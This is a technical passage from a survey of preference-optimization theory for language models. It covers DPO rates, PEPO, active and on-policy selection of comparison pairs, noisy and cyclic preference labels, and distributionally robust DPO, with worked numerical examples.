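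A loss of order $1/\log n$ can arise on a second prompt with two equally common responses whose rewards differ by $1/\log n$. Even with perfectly estimated rewards, DPO at $\beta\ge1/(2\log n)$ chooses the worse response at least 12% of the time, losing at least $0.12/\log n$ on this prompt. A smaller $\beta$ would reduce this loss but bring back the failure on the original prompt. At 10,000 pairs, the unavoidable loss on the second prompt is 0.013, which is close to $1/\sqrt n$. The difference in rates becomes large only with much more data. At 100 million pairs, the loss is 0.006, compared with 0.0001 for $1/\sqrt n$.

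In summarization experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the advantage of chi-squared preference optimization over DPO likewise depended on the settings. At $\beta=0.05$, a standard choice, the win rates after one epoch were 56.5% for chi-squared preference optimization and 55.8% for DPO, a difference within the noise. After four epochs they were 48.0% and 38.0%. At $\beta=0.005$, they were 50.6% and 14.7% after one epoch.

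### PEPO when the sampling policy is unknown

Chi-squared preference optimization uses the reference probability of a response to approximate how often the response occurs in the data. This approximation can fail when the responses came from other models. PEPO, the ensemble method of Barla and colleagues, avoids this approximation by measuring uncertainty by how much its policies disagree.

It splits the dataset into $L$ parts and trains one policy on each, with a DPO loss shifted slightly toward smaller reward differences. After adjusting the policies' probabilities to a common scale, it gives each response a final probability proportional to the lowest of its $L$ adjusted probabilities. For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, and one policy gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Ignoring the adjustment, the minima are 0.1 and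 0.6, so the final probability of the first response is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, which is below the average of 0.25. Summing the minima over all possible responses is impossible for a language model, but developers can sample from the final policy by drawing responses from one of the $L$ policies and rejecting some of them.

For finite sets of $|\mathcal X|$ prompts and $|\mathcal A|$ responses, Barla and colleagues bound PEPO's regularized gap by the smaller of

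$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\,e^{R_{\max}}|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2}{n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{C_\infty(\pi^*)\,e^{R_{\max}}|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2}{\beta n},$$

up to logarithmic factors and powers of $R_{\max}$. The second expression has the $1/(\beta n)$ form that the KL identity leads one to expect. The method needs to know neither the sampling policy nor $C(\pi^*)$.

The bound is not useful for language models because it treats every response as a separate item, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ ten-token responses. The theory also requires more ensemble members than the experiments used. With one prompt, three responses and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem sets $L=19$, whereas two or three members were enough to stabilize the win rates of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Finding a method that handles general policy classes without knowledge of the sampling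 policy remains an open problem.

A small simulation by Barla and colleagues shows why knowledge of the sampling policy matters. The sampling policy produces three responses with probabilities 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03, and the second is the best. The best policy therefore has a concentrability of 1.08, while the worst-covered policy has 33. When the reference policy equals the sampling policy, both PEPO and chi-squared preference optimization outperform DPO. The simulation then switches to a reference policy that produces the third response 99.95% of the time. Chi-squared preference optimization fails in this case because it heavily penalizes the best response for being rare under the reference, even though that response has abundant data. DPO also fails, but PEPO still finds the best response.

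The same mismatch occurs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from many models. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on this dataset with PEPO reached a best win rate of 76.1% against the initial model, compared with 70.7% for chi-squared preference optimization. However, PEPO needs several sets of adapter weights to generate text, and it does not produce a single model that developers could train further.

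### Order 1/n without log-linear policies

The $1/n$ rate for the KL divergence does not depend on the log-linear form. *Alignment as Distribution Learning* (Yun and colleagues, 2025) proves it for any finite policy class, under a preference model that refers directly to the target policy:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\gamma\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}\Big).$$

Maximizing the likelihood of the labels under this model amounts to using DPO's loss without the reference policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy satisfies

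$$\mathbb E_x\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The coverage coefficient $C_\Pi$ compares the squared error of the log-probabilities under the target policy with the same error under the sampling policy, after centering, and takes the worst case over the class. Like $\kappa$, it can be finite when the density ratio is infinite.

For DPO with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=\gamma$, the preference model and the loss are the same as those above, so the theorem applies directly. With any other reference policy, DPO's labels would not follow the preference model that Yun and colleagues assume. The theorem bounds the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the learned one, which is the reverse of the direction in the regularized gap. Yun and colleagues show that the two directions agree up to a constant factor, so multiplying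 by $\beta$ gives a regularized gap of order $C_\Pi\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/(\beta n)$, the same form as the log-linear result.

The constant is large for long responses. It can grow exponentially with $R$, the bound on the centered log-probabilities. If two 100-token responses have average token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, their log-probabilities differ by about 22, and $e^{22}$ is more than three billion.

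## Choosing which pairs to compare

A developer with a labeling budget has three options: label a random sample of existing pairs, select the most informative pairs from that pool, or generate new pairs from the model as it trains. Random sampling is hard to improve on when the pool already varies in every direction that matters. Selecting informative pairs helps when most of the pool is repetitive. New pairs are worth generating when the pool lacks the kind of responses that the optimal policy would produce.

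### What an informative set of pairs looks like

Optimal design is the branch of statistics that chooses observations to make an estimate as precise as possible. The precision of DPO's estimate depends on the Fisher information from the large-sample limit, which for a set $S$ of pairs is

$$H(S)=\beta^2\sum_{i\in S}p_i(1-p_i)\,u_iu_i^\top.$$

D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of $H(S)$, which minimizes the volume of the confidence ellipsoid around the estimate (*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2024). E-optimal design maximizes the smallest eigenvalue instead, which limits the error in the direction where the estimate is least certain.

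The table applies both criteria to the three-response example with rewards 1, 0 and $-1$. It shows how many labels each mix of comparisons needs relative to the best mix.

| Share of $a$–$b$, $b$–$c$ and $a$–$c$ pairs | Labels to match the best determinant | Labels to match the best smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 4.1 times as many | 34 times as many |
| One third each | 1.05 | 1.12 |
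| 47%, 47%, 6% (D-optimal) | 1 | 1.45 |
| 26%, 26%, 48% (E-optimal) | 1.12 | 1 |

D-optimal design mostly avoids comparing $a$ with $c$ because annotators' choices between them are predictable. E-optimal design favors that comparison because the difference between $a$ and $c$ is the hardest to estimate. Both designs improve greatly on the lopsided pool, but an even split comes within 12% of the best on either criterion.

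Before buying labels, developers can check whether their pool resembles the first row or the second. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the pool's feature differences. When choices are near even, the squared error of the predicted log-ratio difference for a pair $u$ is proportional to $u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u$. The average of $u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u$ over the pool is always $d$, so its maximum is at least $d$. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the D-optimal mix lowers the maximum to $d$. The pool's maximum divided by $d$ is therefore the factor by which selection can reduce the labels needed for the worst-predicted pair. This ratio is 25 for the lopsided pool above and 1 for the even one.

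Selection improves this constant but does not change the dependence on $n$. Das and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $d/\sqrt n$ on the reward gap when the possible responses form a $d$-dimensional hypercube. Their active method matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor and a constant from the sigmoid.

### Active selection for DPO

The matrix $H(S)$ depends on the preference probabilities $p_i$, which nobody knows in advance. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, handle this by alternating between selection and training. Their algorithm, ADPO, starts with a small multiple of the identity matrix as $H$ and repeats four steps:

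1. Fit DPO to the labels collected so far and use it to estimate each $p_i$.
2. Find the unlabeled pair that would raise $\log\det H$ the most. This is the pair with the largest value of $p_i(1-p_i)\,u_i^\top H^{-1}u_i$.
3. Ask an annotator to label it.
4. Add its contribution to $H$.

For log-linear policies with bounded features and parameters, they prove that the largest error in the predicted log-odds over the whole pool is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, of order

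$$d\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

up to further logarithms. The data-weighted error from the earlier derivation is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$ because it averages over pairs, whereas this bound covers the worst one.

The theorem also requires a diverse pool. ADPO labels each prompt at most once, so it can run out of informative pairs. Kveton and colleagues assume that the best remaining pair is always at least a fixed fraction as informative as any pair in the pool, including those already used, but they do not derive a value for that fraction. If only ten pairs in a pool involve response $c$, the fraction becomes tiny once annotators have labeled all ten.

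A second version, ADPO+, starts with pairs that are already labeled and uses all of those labels to choose which pairs to train on, so it saves computation but not labels. In a simulation with 384 image features and 65,536 pairs, ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 training pairs to match the maximum error of 32,768 random ones. ADPO, which does save labels, came second on maximum error and was never worse than random selection on that measure. In experiments with two language models and 5,000 prompts, the differences in accuracy were much less clear. *ActiveDPO* (Lin et al., 2026) extends selection to nonlinear rewards by using the language model itself as the reward model, and reports better results than earlier selection methods.

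### Precision about what?

A design that estimates all parameters well may use labels on differences that do not affect the outcome. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, consider a learner that only has to predict which response wins. If a confidence interval for the log-odds runs from 1 to 5, the winner is already clear, whereas a narrower interval from $-0.2$ to 0.3 leaves it uncertain because the interval includes zero. They therefore choose the mix of pairs that minimizes the largest ratio of standard error to absolute log-odds. The number of labels needed grows with the square of that ratio, so it can rise a hundredfold when the log-odds of the hardest pair fall from 1 to 0.1. If there are no exact ties, the leading term of their guarantee matches a lower bound up to a constant that depends on the largest log-odds.

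This criterion suits a reward model used to pick the best of several responses. DPO also depends on the size of each reward difference. With $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference policy over two responses, the optimal policy chooses the better response 73% of the time if the reward difference is 0.1, and 99% of the time if it is 0.5. Mistaking the winner of a near-tie, however, reduces the reward only slightly.

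Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, weight errors by their effect on the regularized gap. They also address bias in cheap labels from language models. A model's judgments may agree with people's on average over ordinary pairs, but selecting pairs changes the mix, and biases that used to cancel may no longer do so.

Their model gives human labels log-odds of $X^\top\theta$ and judge labels log-odds of $X^\top\theta+W^\top a$, where $X$ holds the reward features of a pair, $W$ describes what sways the judge, and both $\theta$ and $a$ are unknown. Suppose the judge likes long responses, and the response that scores higher on some reward feature is always longer by the same amount. Judge labels then provide no information about how much people value that feature, because the judge's taste for length explains the labels equally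 well. If the higher-scoring response is longer in half the pairs and equally long in the rest, half of the information remains. If it is longer in half the pairs and shorter by the same amount in the other half, all of the information remains when the choices are near-even.

In general, write $A$ for the information about $\theta$, $D$ for the information about $a$, and $C$ for their cross term, all per judge label, with $A$ including the human labels. The usable information is $I=A-CD^{-1}C^\top$. Du and colleagues choose the mix of pairs $\xi$ that minimizes

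$$\Phi(\xi)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(G\,I(\xi)^{-1}\big),$$

where $G$ is the second derivative of the regularized gap with respect to the reward parameters.

Their lower bound applies to a fixed mix $\xi$ with $n$ judge labels. As $n$ grows, no estimator can keep its expected regularized gap below about $\Phi(\xi)/n$ for every parameter in a neighborhood of radius proportional to $n^{-1/2}$. A specific estimator attains the bound if trusted human labels remain a fixed positive share of the judge labels and it starts from a good enough initial estimate. If the human share shrinks to zero, the lower bound still holds as long as the judge labels can separate $\theta$ from $a$, but the attainment result no longer applies. The theorem is asymptotic, so it does not show how many labels are needed before $\Phi(\xi)/n$ is accurate.

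The theorem also assumes that $W$ is known. When developers estimate it from past labels, errors in $W$ can make the design that should be better perform worse. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model responses, the method still reduced average regret by 29.1% compared with a design that ignores the judge's bias. That figure is an average over 17 judges, 15 budgets and 15 data splits.

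### Random pairs as a baseline

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested selection in online DPO, where the current policy generates the candidate pairs. The selection method first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. With models of up to 7 billion parameters and AI judges, it gave almost no improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

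The exception was stability. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on harmlessness data with one of the judges, random selection lowered its benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 because some runs collapsed. Active selection left accuracy essentially unchanged. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

The result is stronger evidence against this method than against optimal design in general. Pairs with large differences in implicit reward tend to be lopsided and add little to $H$, and Oh and colleagues did not test a D-optimal method. Still, their explanation for why random pairs do well fits the table above. They suggest that responses from the current policy are already varied and relevant, so selection has little left to improve.

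### Generating pairs from the current policy

No selection method can find a response that is missing from the pool. On-policy DPO changes the pool itself. In the version that Kim and colleagues analyze, each round has three steps:

1. Draw $n$ prompts and sample two responses to each from the current policy.
2. Have an annotator label the pairs.
3. Minimize the DPO loss on the new batch alone, with the original reference policy.

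To see why this helps, suppose the current parameter is within distance $r_k$ of $\theta^*$. Let $C(r)$ be the coverage number of the optimal policy in the worst case over all sampling policies within distance $r$ of it. It equals 1 at $r=0$ and never exceeds $e^{2r}$. Kim and colleagues show that after one more round, the distance is at most $r_{k+1}$, with

$$r_{k+1}^2=\frac{A}{n}\,C(r_k).$$

The factor $A$ combines the dimension, the temperature and a logarithm of $n$. A smaller distance means better coverage, so the next batch of the same size gives a smaller error.

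For example, suppose $C(r)=e^{2r}$, the initial distance is 5, and each batch is just large enough to halve that distance in the first round. If $A$ is treated as constant, the bound on the distance falls from 5 to 2.5, 0.21, 0.021 and 0.017 over four rounds. It stops improving there because coverage is close to 1 and only the ordinary sampling error of a single batch remains. A learner that kept sampling from the initial policy would need about 21,000 batches to get the bound that the on-policy learner gets from four.

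For the first step to make progress, each round needs at least on the order of $C(R)$ labels, where $R$ bounds the initial distance. Suppose there are ten features, $\beta R=1$, and the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance under the optimal policy is 0.1. To halve the distance each round, the factor in front of $C(R)$ must then exceed one million, even before the logarithm is included. The theorem explains why on-policy sampling helps, but developers cannot use it to set a batch size.

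### The two orders at 0.1 and 0.01

To reach a parameter error of $\varepsilon$, on-policy DPO needs $\log(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds and a total number of labels of order

$$\max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C(R)\log\frac R\varepsilon\Big),$$

if $\beta$ is of order $1/R$. Kim and colleagues' lower bound for learners that sample only from the base policy is of order $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. The table ignores constants and uses $R=5$ and $C(R)=e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ for the totals.

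| | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| On-policy total | 86,000 | 250,000 |
| Total when sampling only from the base policy | 2.2 million | 220 million |

The paper's summary gives the on-policy total as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ times the coverage number. This holds at $\varepsilon=0.1$, but at $\varepsilon=0.01$ the $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ term is larger, and as $\varepsilon$ shrinks further the on-policy total also grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Better coverage cannot remove this term, because annotators' choices remain random even when every pair is relevant. The advantage of on-policy sampling therefore levels off at a factor of $C(R)/R^2$, about 880 in this example.

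Kim and colleagues show that batches can shrink after the first round if the coverage number grows faster than the square of the distance, as long as a large final batch provides the desired precision. The total number of labels is then of the same order as the first and last batches combined. This suggests collecting most labels early, when coverage is poor, and at the end.

They also combine on-policy sampling with optimal design. In each of two rounds, half of the pairs come from the current policy and half from a fixed design that developers can compute before training. The design ensures that the first round covers every feature direction, so the second round can estimate the differences that matter under the optimal policy. When error is weighted by the optimal policy's feature covariance, the number of labels is of order $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, with no coverage number. Computing the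 design requires solving an optimization problem over all responses for every prompt, which is impossible for a language model without further approximation.

In an experiment on summarizing Reddit posts with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while offline DPO leveled off and then got worse. However, the offline run trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round, so the on-policy run received five times as many labels. The experiment therefore shows that fresh pairs help when training time is equal, but not whether they help when both runs receive the same number of labels.

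### Exploration bonuses

On-policy sampling finds a good response only if the current policy produces it often enough. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) describes an alternative called XPO, which runs DPO in rounds and adds an optimistic term to the loss. The term treats uncertain responses as if they were good, so that the policy generates them and annotators label them. Offline, the opposite approach, pessimism, helps because no new labels arrive to correct an overestimate.

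Like SE-POPO, the bonus method discussed earlier, XPO has a guarantee on the number of labels it needs. But in the worst case, a bonus does not eliminate the need for many samples at the start. Kim and colleagues cite proofs that any learner, online or offline, needs about as many samples as the coverage number if it starts from a policy that almost never produces the best response.

### Savings in training steps

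Shi, Zhou and Du's own results concern a different cost. They assume that every gradient is exact, which amounts to knowing the preference probability of every pair. They then ask how many gradient steps DPO needs when each response has its own parameter and rewards lie between 0 and 1. After $T$ steps, the largest error in the implicit reward differences is at most

$$0.588^{T}\ \text{ with uniform sampling},\qquad 0.611^{\,2^T-1}\ \text{ with their mixed sampler}.$$

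Reaching an error of 0.01 takes 9 steps under the first bound and 4 under the second. Reaching an error of 0.000001 takes 27 steps under the first and 5 under the second.

The mixed sampler combines uniformly sampled pairs with pairs whose implicit rewards differ greatly. The sigmoid is flatter where the reward difference is large, so uniform sampling corrects errors on these pairs more slowly. Sampling them more often compensates for this, and with the right learning rate, the error after each step is then proportional to the square of the error before it.

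This advice conflicts with optimal design, which tends to avoid lopsided pairs. Exact gradients have no label noise, and showing a lopsided pair more often can offset the flat sigmoid, but with real labels each repetition costs money and brings little information. Shi, Zhou and Du also analyze noisy gradients, where the mixed samplers quickly reach an error of at most 14 times the noise level but are not guaranteed to go lower unless more labels are collected to reduce the noise.

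He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, separate the two costs in a single bound. They study iterative DPO in which each round's policy becomes the next round's reference. The KL penalty then no longer ties the policy to the original model, so the target is the policy that maximizes reward. They add momentum, which pushes each update further in the direction of the last one by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $T$ rounds of $N$ labels each and constant coverage, the reward gap is at most of order

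$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\beta}{T}+\frac{T}{(1-\alpha)\beta\sqrt N},$$

ignoring logarithms. Momentum shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. With the best number of rounds, the sum is of order $N^{-1/4}$ for every $\alpha$, so momentum reaches the same error in fewer rounds but does not reduce the number of labels each round needs. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, two rounds with momentum gave a win rate of 37.5%, against 37.7% for three rounds without it.

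### What the on-policy rates require

The rates for on-policy DPO assume that new labels arrive every round and follow the true preferences. Human annotators may take days to label a batch, so developers often use a reward model or an AI judge instead, as Kim and colleagues do in their experiments. The policy then converges to the judge's preferences, including any biases, and further rounds don't correct them.

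The optimal policy must also lie in the policy class. Otherwise, Kim and colleagues note, there is an additional error term that more rounds do not remove. Their Euclidean bound also requires the optimal policy's responses to vary in every feature direction. If the policy almost always gives the same answer, the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance is close to zero, and the required batch size is very large.

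Finally, each round must minimize the DPO loss exactly over a bounded set of parameters, which Shi, Zhou and Du consider impractical. Developers train a neural network for a limited number of steps, so the policy that generates the next batch may be further from $\theta^*$ than the theorem assumes, which would make coverage worse.

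## Labels that do not follow the Bradley-Terry model

When labels do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's estimate still converges at the same rate as the dataset grows, but to the parameter that best fits the labels. This parameter generally differs from the true parameter $\theta^*$, and adding more pairs does not remove the difference.

A small change to the earlier proof shows this. Let $q_i$ be the actual probability that annotators prefer the first response in pair $i$, and let $p_i(\theta)=\sigma(\beta(\theta-\theta_0)^\top u_i)$ be the probability that the parameter $\theta$ predicts. The best-fitting parameter $\theta^\dagger$ minimizes the expected DPO loss. If it lies inside the ball of allowed parameters, the expected gradient there is zero:

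$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big(q_i-p_i(\theta^\dagger)\big)u_i=0.$$

The individual terms can be large, but they cancel. The gradient of the observed loss is then

$$\nabla L_n(\theta^\dagger)=-\frac\beta n\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-q_i)\,u_i,$$

which has mean zero whatever the $q_i$ are. The rest of the proof only needs independent labels and terms $\ell_i-q_i$ that have mean zero and lie between $-1$ and $1$. The bound of Xu and colleagues for ordinary DPO therefore holds with $\theta^\dagger$ in place of $\theta^*$, and

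$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\hat\Sigma}\le\|\hat\theta-\theta^\dagger\|_{\hat\Sigma}+\|\theta^\dagger-\theta^*\|_{\hat\Sigma}.$$

The first term on the right shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. The second stays the same however many labels annotators add.

The best-fitting parameter also depends on which pairs the annotators see, because the $u_i$ appear in the condition that defines it. Two developers who show different pairs to the same annotators can therefore end up with different policies, even with unlimited labels. When the labels do follow the Bradley-Terry model, the sampling policy affects only the precision of the estimate.

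### Random label flips

Chowdhury and colleagues study labels that flip with a fixed probability $\varepsilon<1/2$, regardless of the prompt and responses. Such flips arise, for instance, if annotators click at random on a share $2\varepsilon$ of the pairs. A response that truly wins with probability $p$ is then recorded as the winner with probability

$$q=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p.$$

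With $p=0.9$ and 10% of labels flipped, $q=0.81+0.01=0.82$. Plain DPO fits log-odds of 1.52 instead of 2.20. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy's log-ratio difference converges to 15.2 when it should be 22.0.

Label flips shrink some log-odds more than others. Near-even log-odds are multiplied by about $1-2\varepsilon$, while very large ones cannot exceed $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, which is 2.20 for 10% flips. In the three-response example with rewards 1, 0 and $-1$, the true log-odds are 1 for $a$ against $b$, 1 for $b$ against $c$, and 2 for $a$ against $c$. After 10% flips they are 0.78, 0.78 and 1.42. Because the first two sum to 1.56 rather than 1.42, no set of rewards reproduces the log-odds of the recorded labels exactly.

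If all three pairs are equally common and $\beta=0.5$, the best-fitting parameter is $(1.47,0,-1.47)$ instead of $(2,0,-2)$, which is 0.75 away. With clean labels, the typical sampling error falls below this distance at about 90 pairs, so adding more pairs beyond that helps little. The resulting policy produces $a$ 78% of the time instead of 87%, and a regularized gap of 0.016 remains even with unlimited data. If annotators compare only $a$ with $b$ and $b$ with $c$, the best-fitting parameter moves to $(1.55,0,-1.55)$.

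Flipping labels at a rate below 50% never changes which response in a pair wins most of the comparisons, so it matters less for a reward model that only ranks responses than for DPO.

### The corrected loss

If the flip rate is known, developers can remove the bias. Write $\mathcal L(h)=\log(1+e^{-h})$ for the DPO loss on a pair, where $h$ is the predicted log-odds in favor of the recorded winner. Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with

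$$\mathcal L_\varepsilon(h)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L(h)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal L(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\mathcal L(h)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,h.$$

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on the clean label. In the example, the correction turns the recorded share of 0.82 back into $(0.82-0.1)/0.8=0.9$. For log-linear policies, the corrected loss is still convex because the added term is linear.

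Chowdhury and colleagues prove that with this loss, flips multiply the order of the earlier bound on the data-weighted error by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the required number of pairs grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. When choices are near even, no method can avoid this increase, because each noisy label carries only $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much information about the log-odds as a clean one. Flips remove an even larger share of the information when one response is strongly preferred, as the large-sample figures in the table show.

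| Flip rate | Log-odds that plain DPO fits when the truth is 2.20 | Pairs needed relative to clean labels, even choices | Pairs needed relative to clean labels, 90% choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.82 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 1.52 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 1.05 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 40% | 0.32 | 25 | 68 |

The linear term keeps rewarding a larger margin for the recorded winner even when the margin is already large, so the corrected loss can fall without limit. When annotators compare the same two responses repeatedly, the loss has no finite minimizer if one response wins at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the comparisons. If the true preference for one response is 90% and 10% of labels are flipped, this happens in 27% of samples of 20 comparisons. The plain DPO loss has no finite minimizer only if all 20 labels agree, which happens about 2% of the time. The theorem avoids the problem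 by assuming bounded parameters.

Assuming the wrong flip rate also biases the estimate, and overestimating the rate is worse than underestimating it. In the same example, assuming 5% flips when the true rate is 10% gives log-odds of 1.78, which is still closer to the true value of 2.20 than plain DPO's estimate. Assuming 15% gives 3.11, and assuming 20% makes the estimate diverge. Chowdhury and colleagues' theorem assumes the flip rate is known, and they suggest tuning it by cross-validation. That is difficult when most choices are near even, because a higher flip rate and smaller reward differences then have almost the same effect on the labels.

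Conservative DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues attribute to Mitchell (2023), is a simpler loss that uses the same flip rate. It adds the terms $(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal L(h)$ and $\varepsilon\mathcal L(-h)$ instead of subtracting one from the other. This in effect flips the labels a second time and lowers the fitted log-odds from 1.52 to 1.13. It may still reduce overfitting in small datasets, but it moves the target further from the true value.

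The other option is to maximize the likelihood of the noisy labels, using $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(h)$ as the predicted probability. Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is a biased estimate of the clean DPO loss. It is, but if the flip rate is right, the expected loss is still smallest at the true log-odds. The stronger argument for their correction is that the likelihood loss is not convex.

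In their experiment, a large GPT-2 model learned to write positive movie reviews from 10,000 pairs, 40% of which had flipped labels. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.99 for the corrected loss, 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99.

Before the flips, the response with the higher reward always won, so the clean labels did not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The target log-odds for every pair were therefore infinite for both the corrected loss and DPO on clean labels, but only 0.41 for plain DPO on the flipped labels. The shared infinite target helps explain why the first two performed alike, but it also makes the experiment a poor test of the error bound, which requires finite log-odds.

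### Cyclic preferences

Random flips distort preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, but some preferences have no underlying reward. Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three responses as $a,b,c$, then $b,c,a$, and then $c,a,b$. Each group is consistent, but two-thirds of all annotators prefer $a$ to $b$, two-thirds $b$ to $c$, and two-thirds $c$ to $a$. No reward can score each response in this cycle above the next.

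Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences are from having a reward. For a given prompt, let $f^*(y,y')$ be the true log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$. The curl of three responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ is the sum of the log-odds around the triangle:

$$\mathrm{curl}(a,b,c)=f^*(a,b)+f^*(b,c)+f^*(c,a).$$

If each log-odds is a difference of rewards, every reward appears in the curl once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the curl is zero. The triangle-curl $\mathcal I$ is the average squared curl over three responses drawn independently from the sampling policy. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, except possibly on pairs that the policy never draws.

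Triangle-curl limits how well DPO can predict labels. If the policy class is flexible enough to represent any reward, the smallest possible excess logistic risk is at most $\mathcal I/24$. If all true and predicted preference probabilities also lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, it is at least $\delta^2\mathcal I/6$. Neither more data nor a larger network can reduce the excess risk below this lower bound. A less flexible class adds an approximation error to the upper bound.

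The proof starts from the score

$$s^*(y)=\mathbb E_{u}\,f^*(y,u),$$

which is the average log-odds of $y$ against a random response $u$ from the sampling policy. Differences in this score approximate $f^*$ better, in mean squared error, than those of any other score. The remaining squared error is exactly $\mathcal I/3$. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most $1/4$, so a squared error of $\mathcal I/3$ costs at most $\frac18\cdot\frac{\mathcal I}3=\frac{\mathcal I}{24}$. When the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the second derivative is at least $\delta(1-\delta)$, which Wills and colleagues round down to $\delta^2$. This gives the lower bound.

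### A worked cycle

Suppose $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each 73% of the time (log-odds of 1), and the sampling policy produces the three responses equally often. This cycle is stronger than the one above. If every annotator ranked the responses consistently, the three majorities could not all exceed two-thirds, so some annotators must have cyclic preferences themselves.

The curl is 3 or $-3$ if the three drawn responses are all different, and 0 otherwise. They are all different with probability $2/9$, so

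$$\mathcal I=\frac29\cdot 9=2,\qquad \frac{\mathcal I}{24}\approx0.083.$$

By symmetry, DPO does best by giving all three responses the same implicit reward, which predicts 50% for every pair. On a pair of different responses, the excess risk is $\log 2$ minus the entropy of a 73% preference, or $0.693-0.582=0.111$. Two independent draws differ two-thirds of the time, so the overall excess risk is about 0.074. The lower bound of Wills and colleagues, with $\delta$ just below 0.269, is 0.024, and it would be 0.066 without their rounding.

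DPO's best-fitting policy here is the reference policy, so training has no effect in the limit. Other choices are more accurate. The ranking $a,b,c$, for example, predicts the more common choice in two of the three pairs and reaches 58% accuracy on pairs of different responses, compared with 50% for a tie. Minimizing the logistic loss gives the most accurate predictions when the predictor can take any form, but not necessarily when it must be a difference of scores.

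The result also depends heavily on the mix of pairs. If annotators never compare $c$ with $a$, rewards of 1, 0 and $-1$ for $a$, $b$ and $c$ fit the remaining labels perfectly. With $\beta=0.5$ and a uniform reference policy, DPO then produces $a$ 87% of the time, although annotators would choose $c$ over $a$ in 73% of comparisons. Leaving out a different pair would make $b$ or $c$ the most likely output. In on-policy DPO, the mix of pairs changes every round, so the target can change too.

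A consistent order does not guarantee a low triangle-curl. If $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $a$ beats $c$, each with log-odds 1, the curl is 1, because the Bradley-Terry model would require log-odds of 2 for $a$ over $c$.

A low triangle-curl also does not mean that DPO has found the right parameter. The labels with 10% random flips have a triangle-curl of only 0.004, which limits the smallest excess risk to 0.0002, yet the best-fitting parameter is 0.75 away from the true one. The excess risk can be small despite this error because it measures how well DPO predicts the recorded labels, including the flipped ones.

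Developers cannot easily measure triangle-curl in existing data. Many preference datasets have only one pair per prompt, so they contain no triangles, and estimating the log-odds around a triangle takes many labels per pair. Wills and colleagues leave an estimator to future work. Their theory also excludes deterministic preferences.

### Preferences that shift after training

Labels can follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and still mislead if the annotators' preferences differ from those of the eventual users. Xu and colleagues address this with distributionally robust DPO, which minimizes the loss under the worst distribution close to the training data:

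$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[\text{DPO loss of }\theta\text{ on }z\big].$$

Here $P_0$ is the distribution of the training pairs and labels, and the radius $\rho$ sets how large a shift to guard against. Xu and colleagues measure the distance $D$ in two ways. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far to turn one distribution into the other. Under the KL divergence, the worst-case distribution reweights pairs and labels that already occur under $P_0$.

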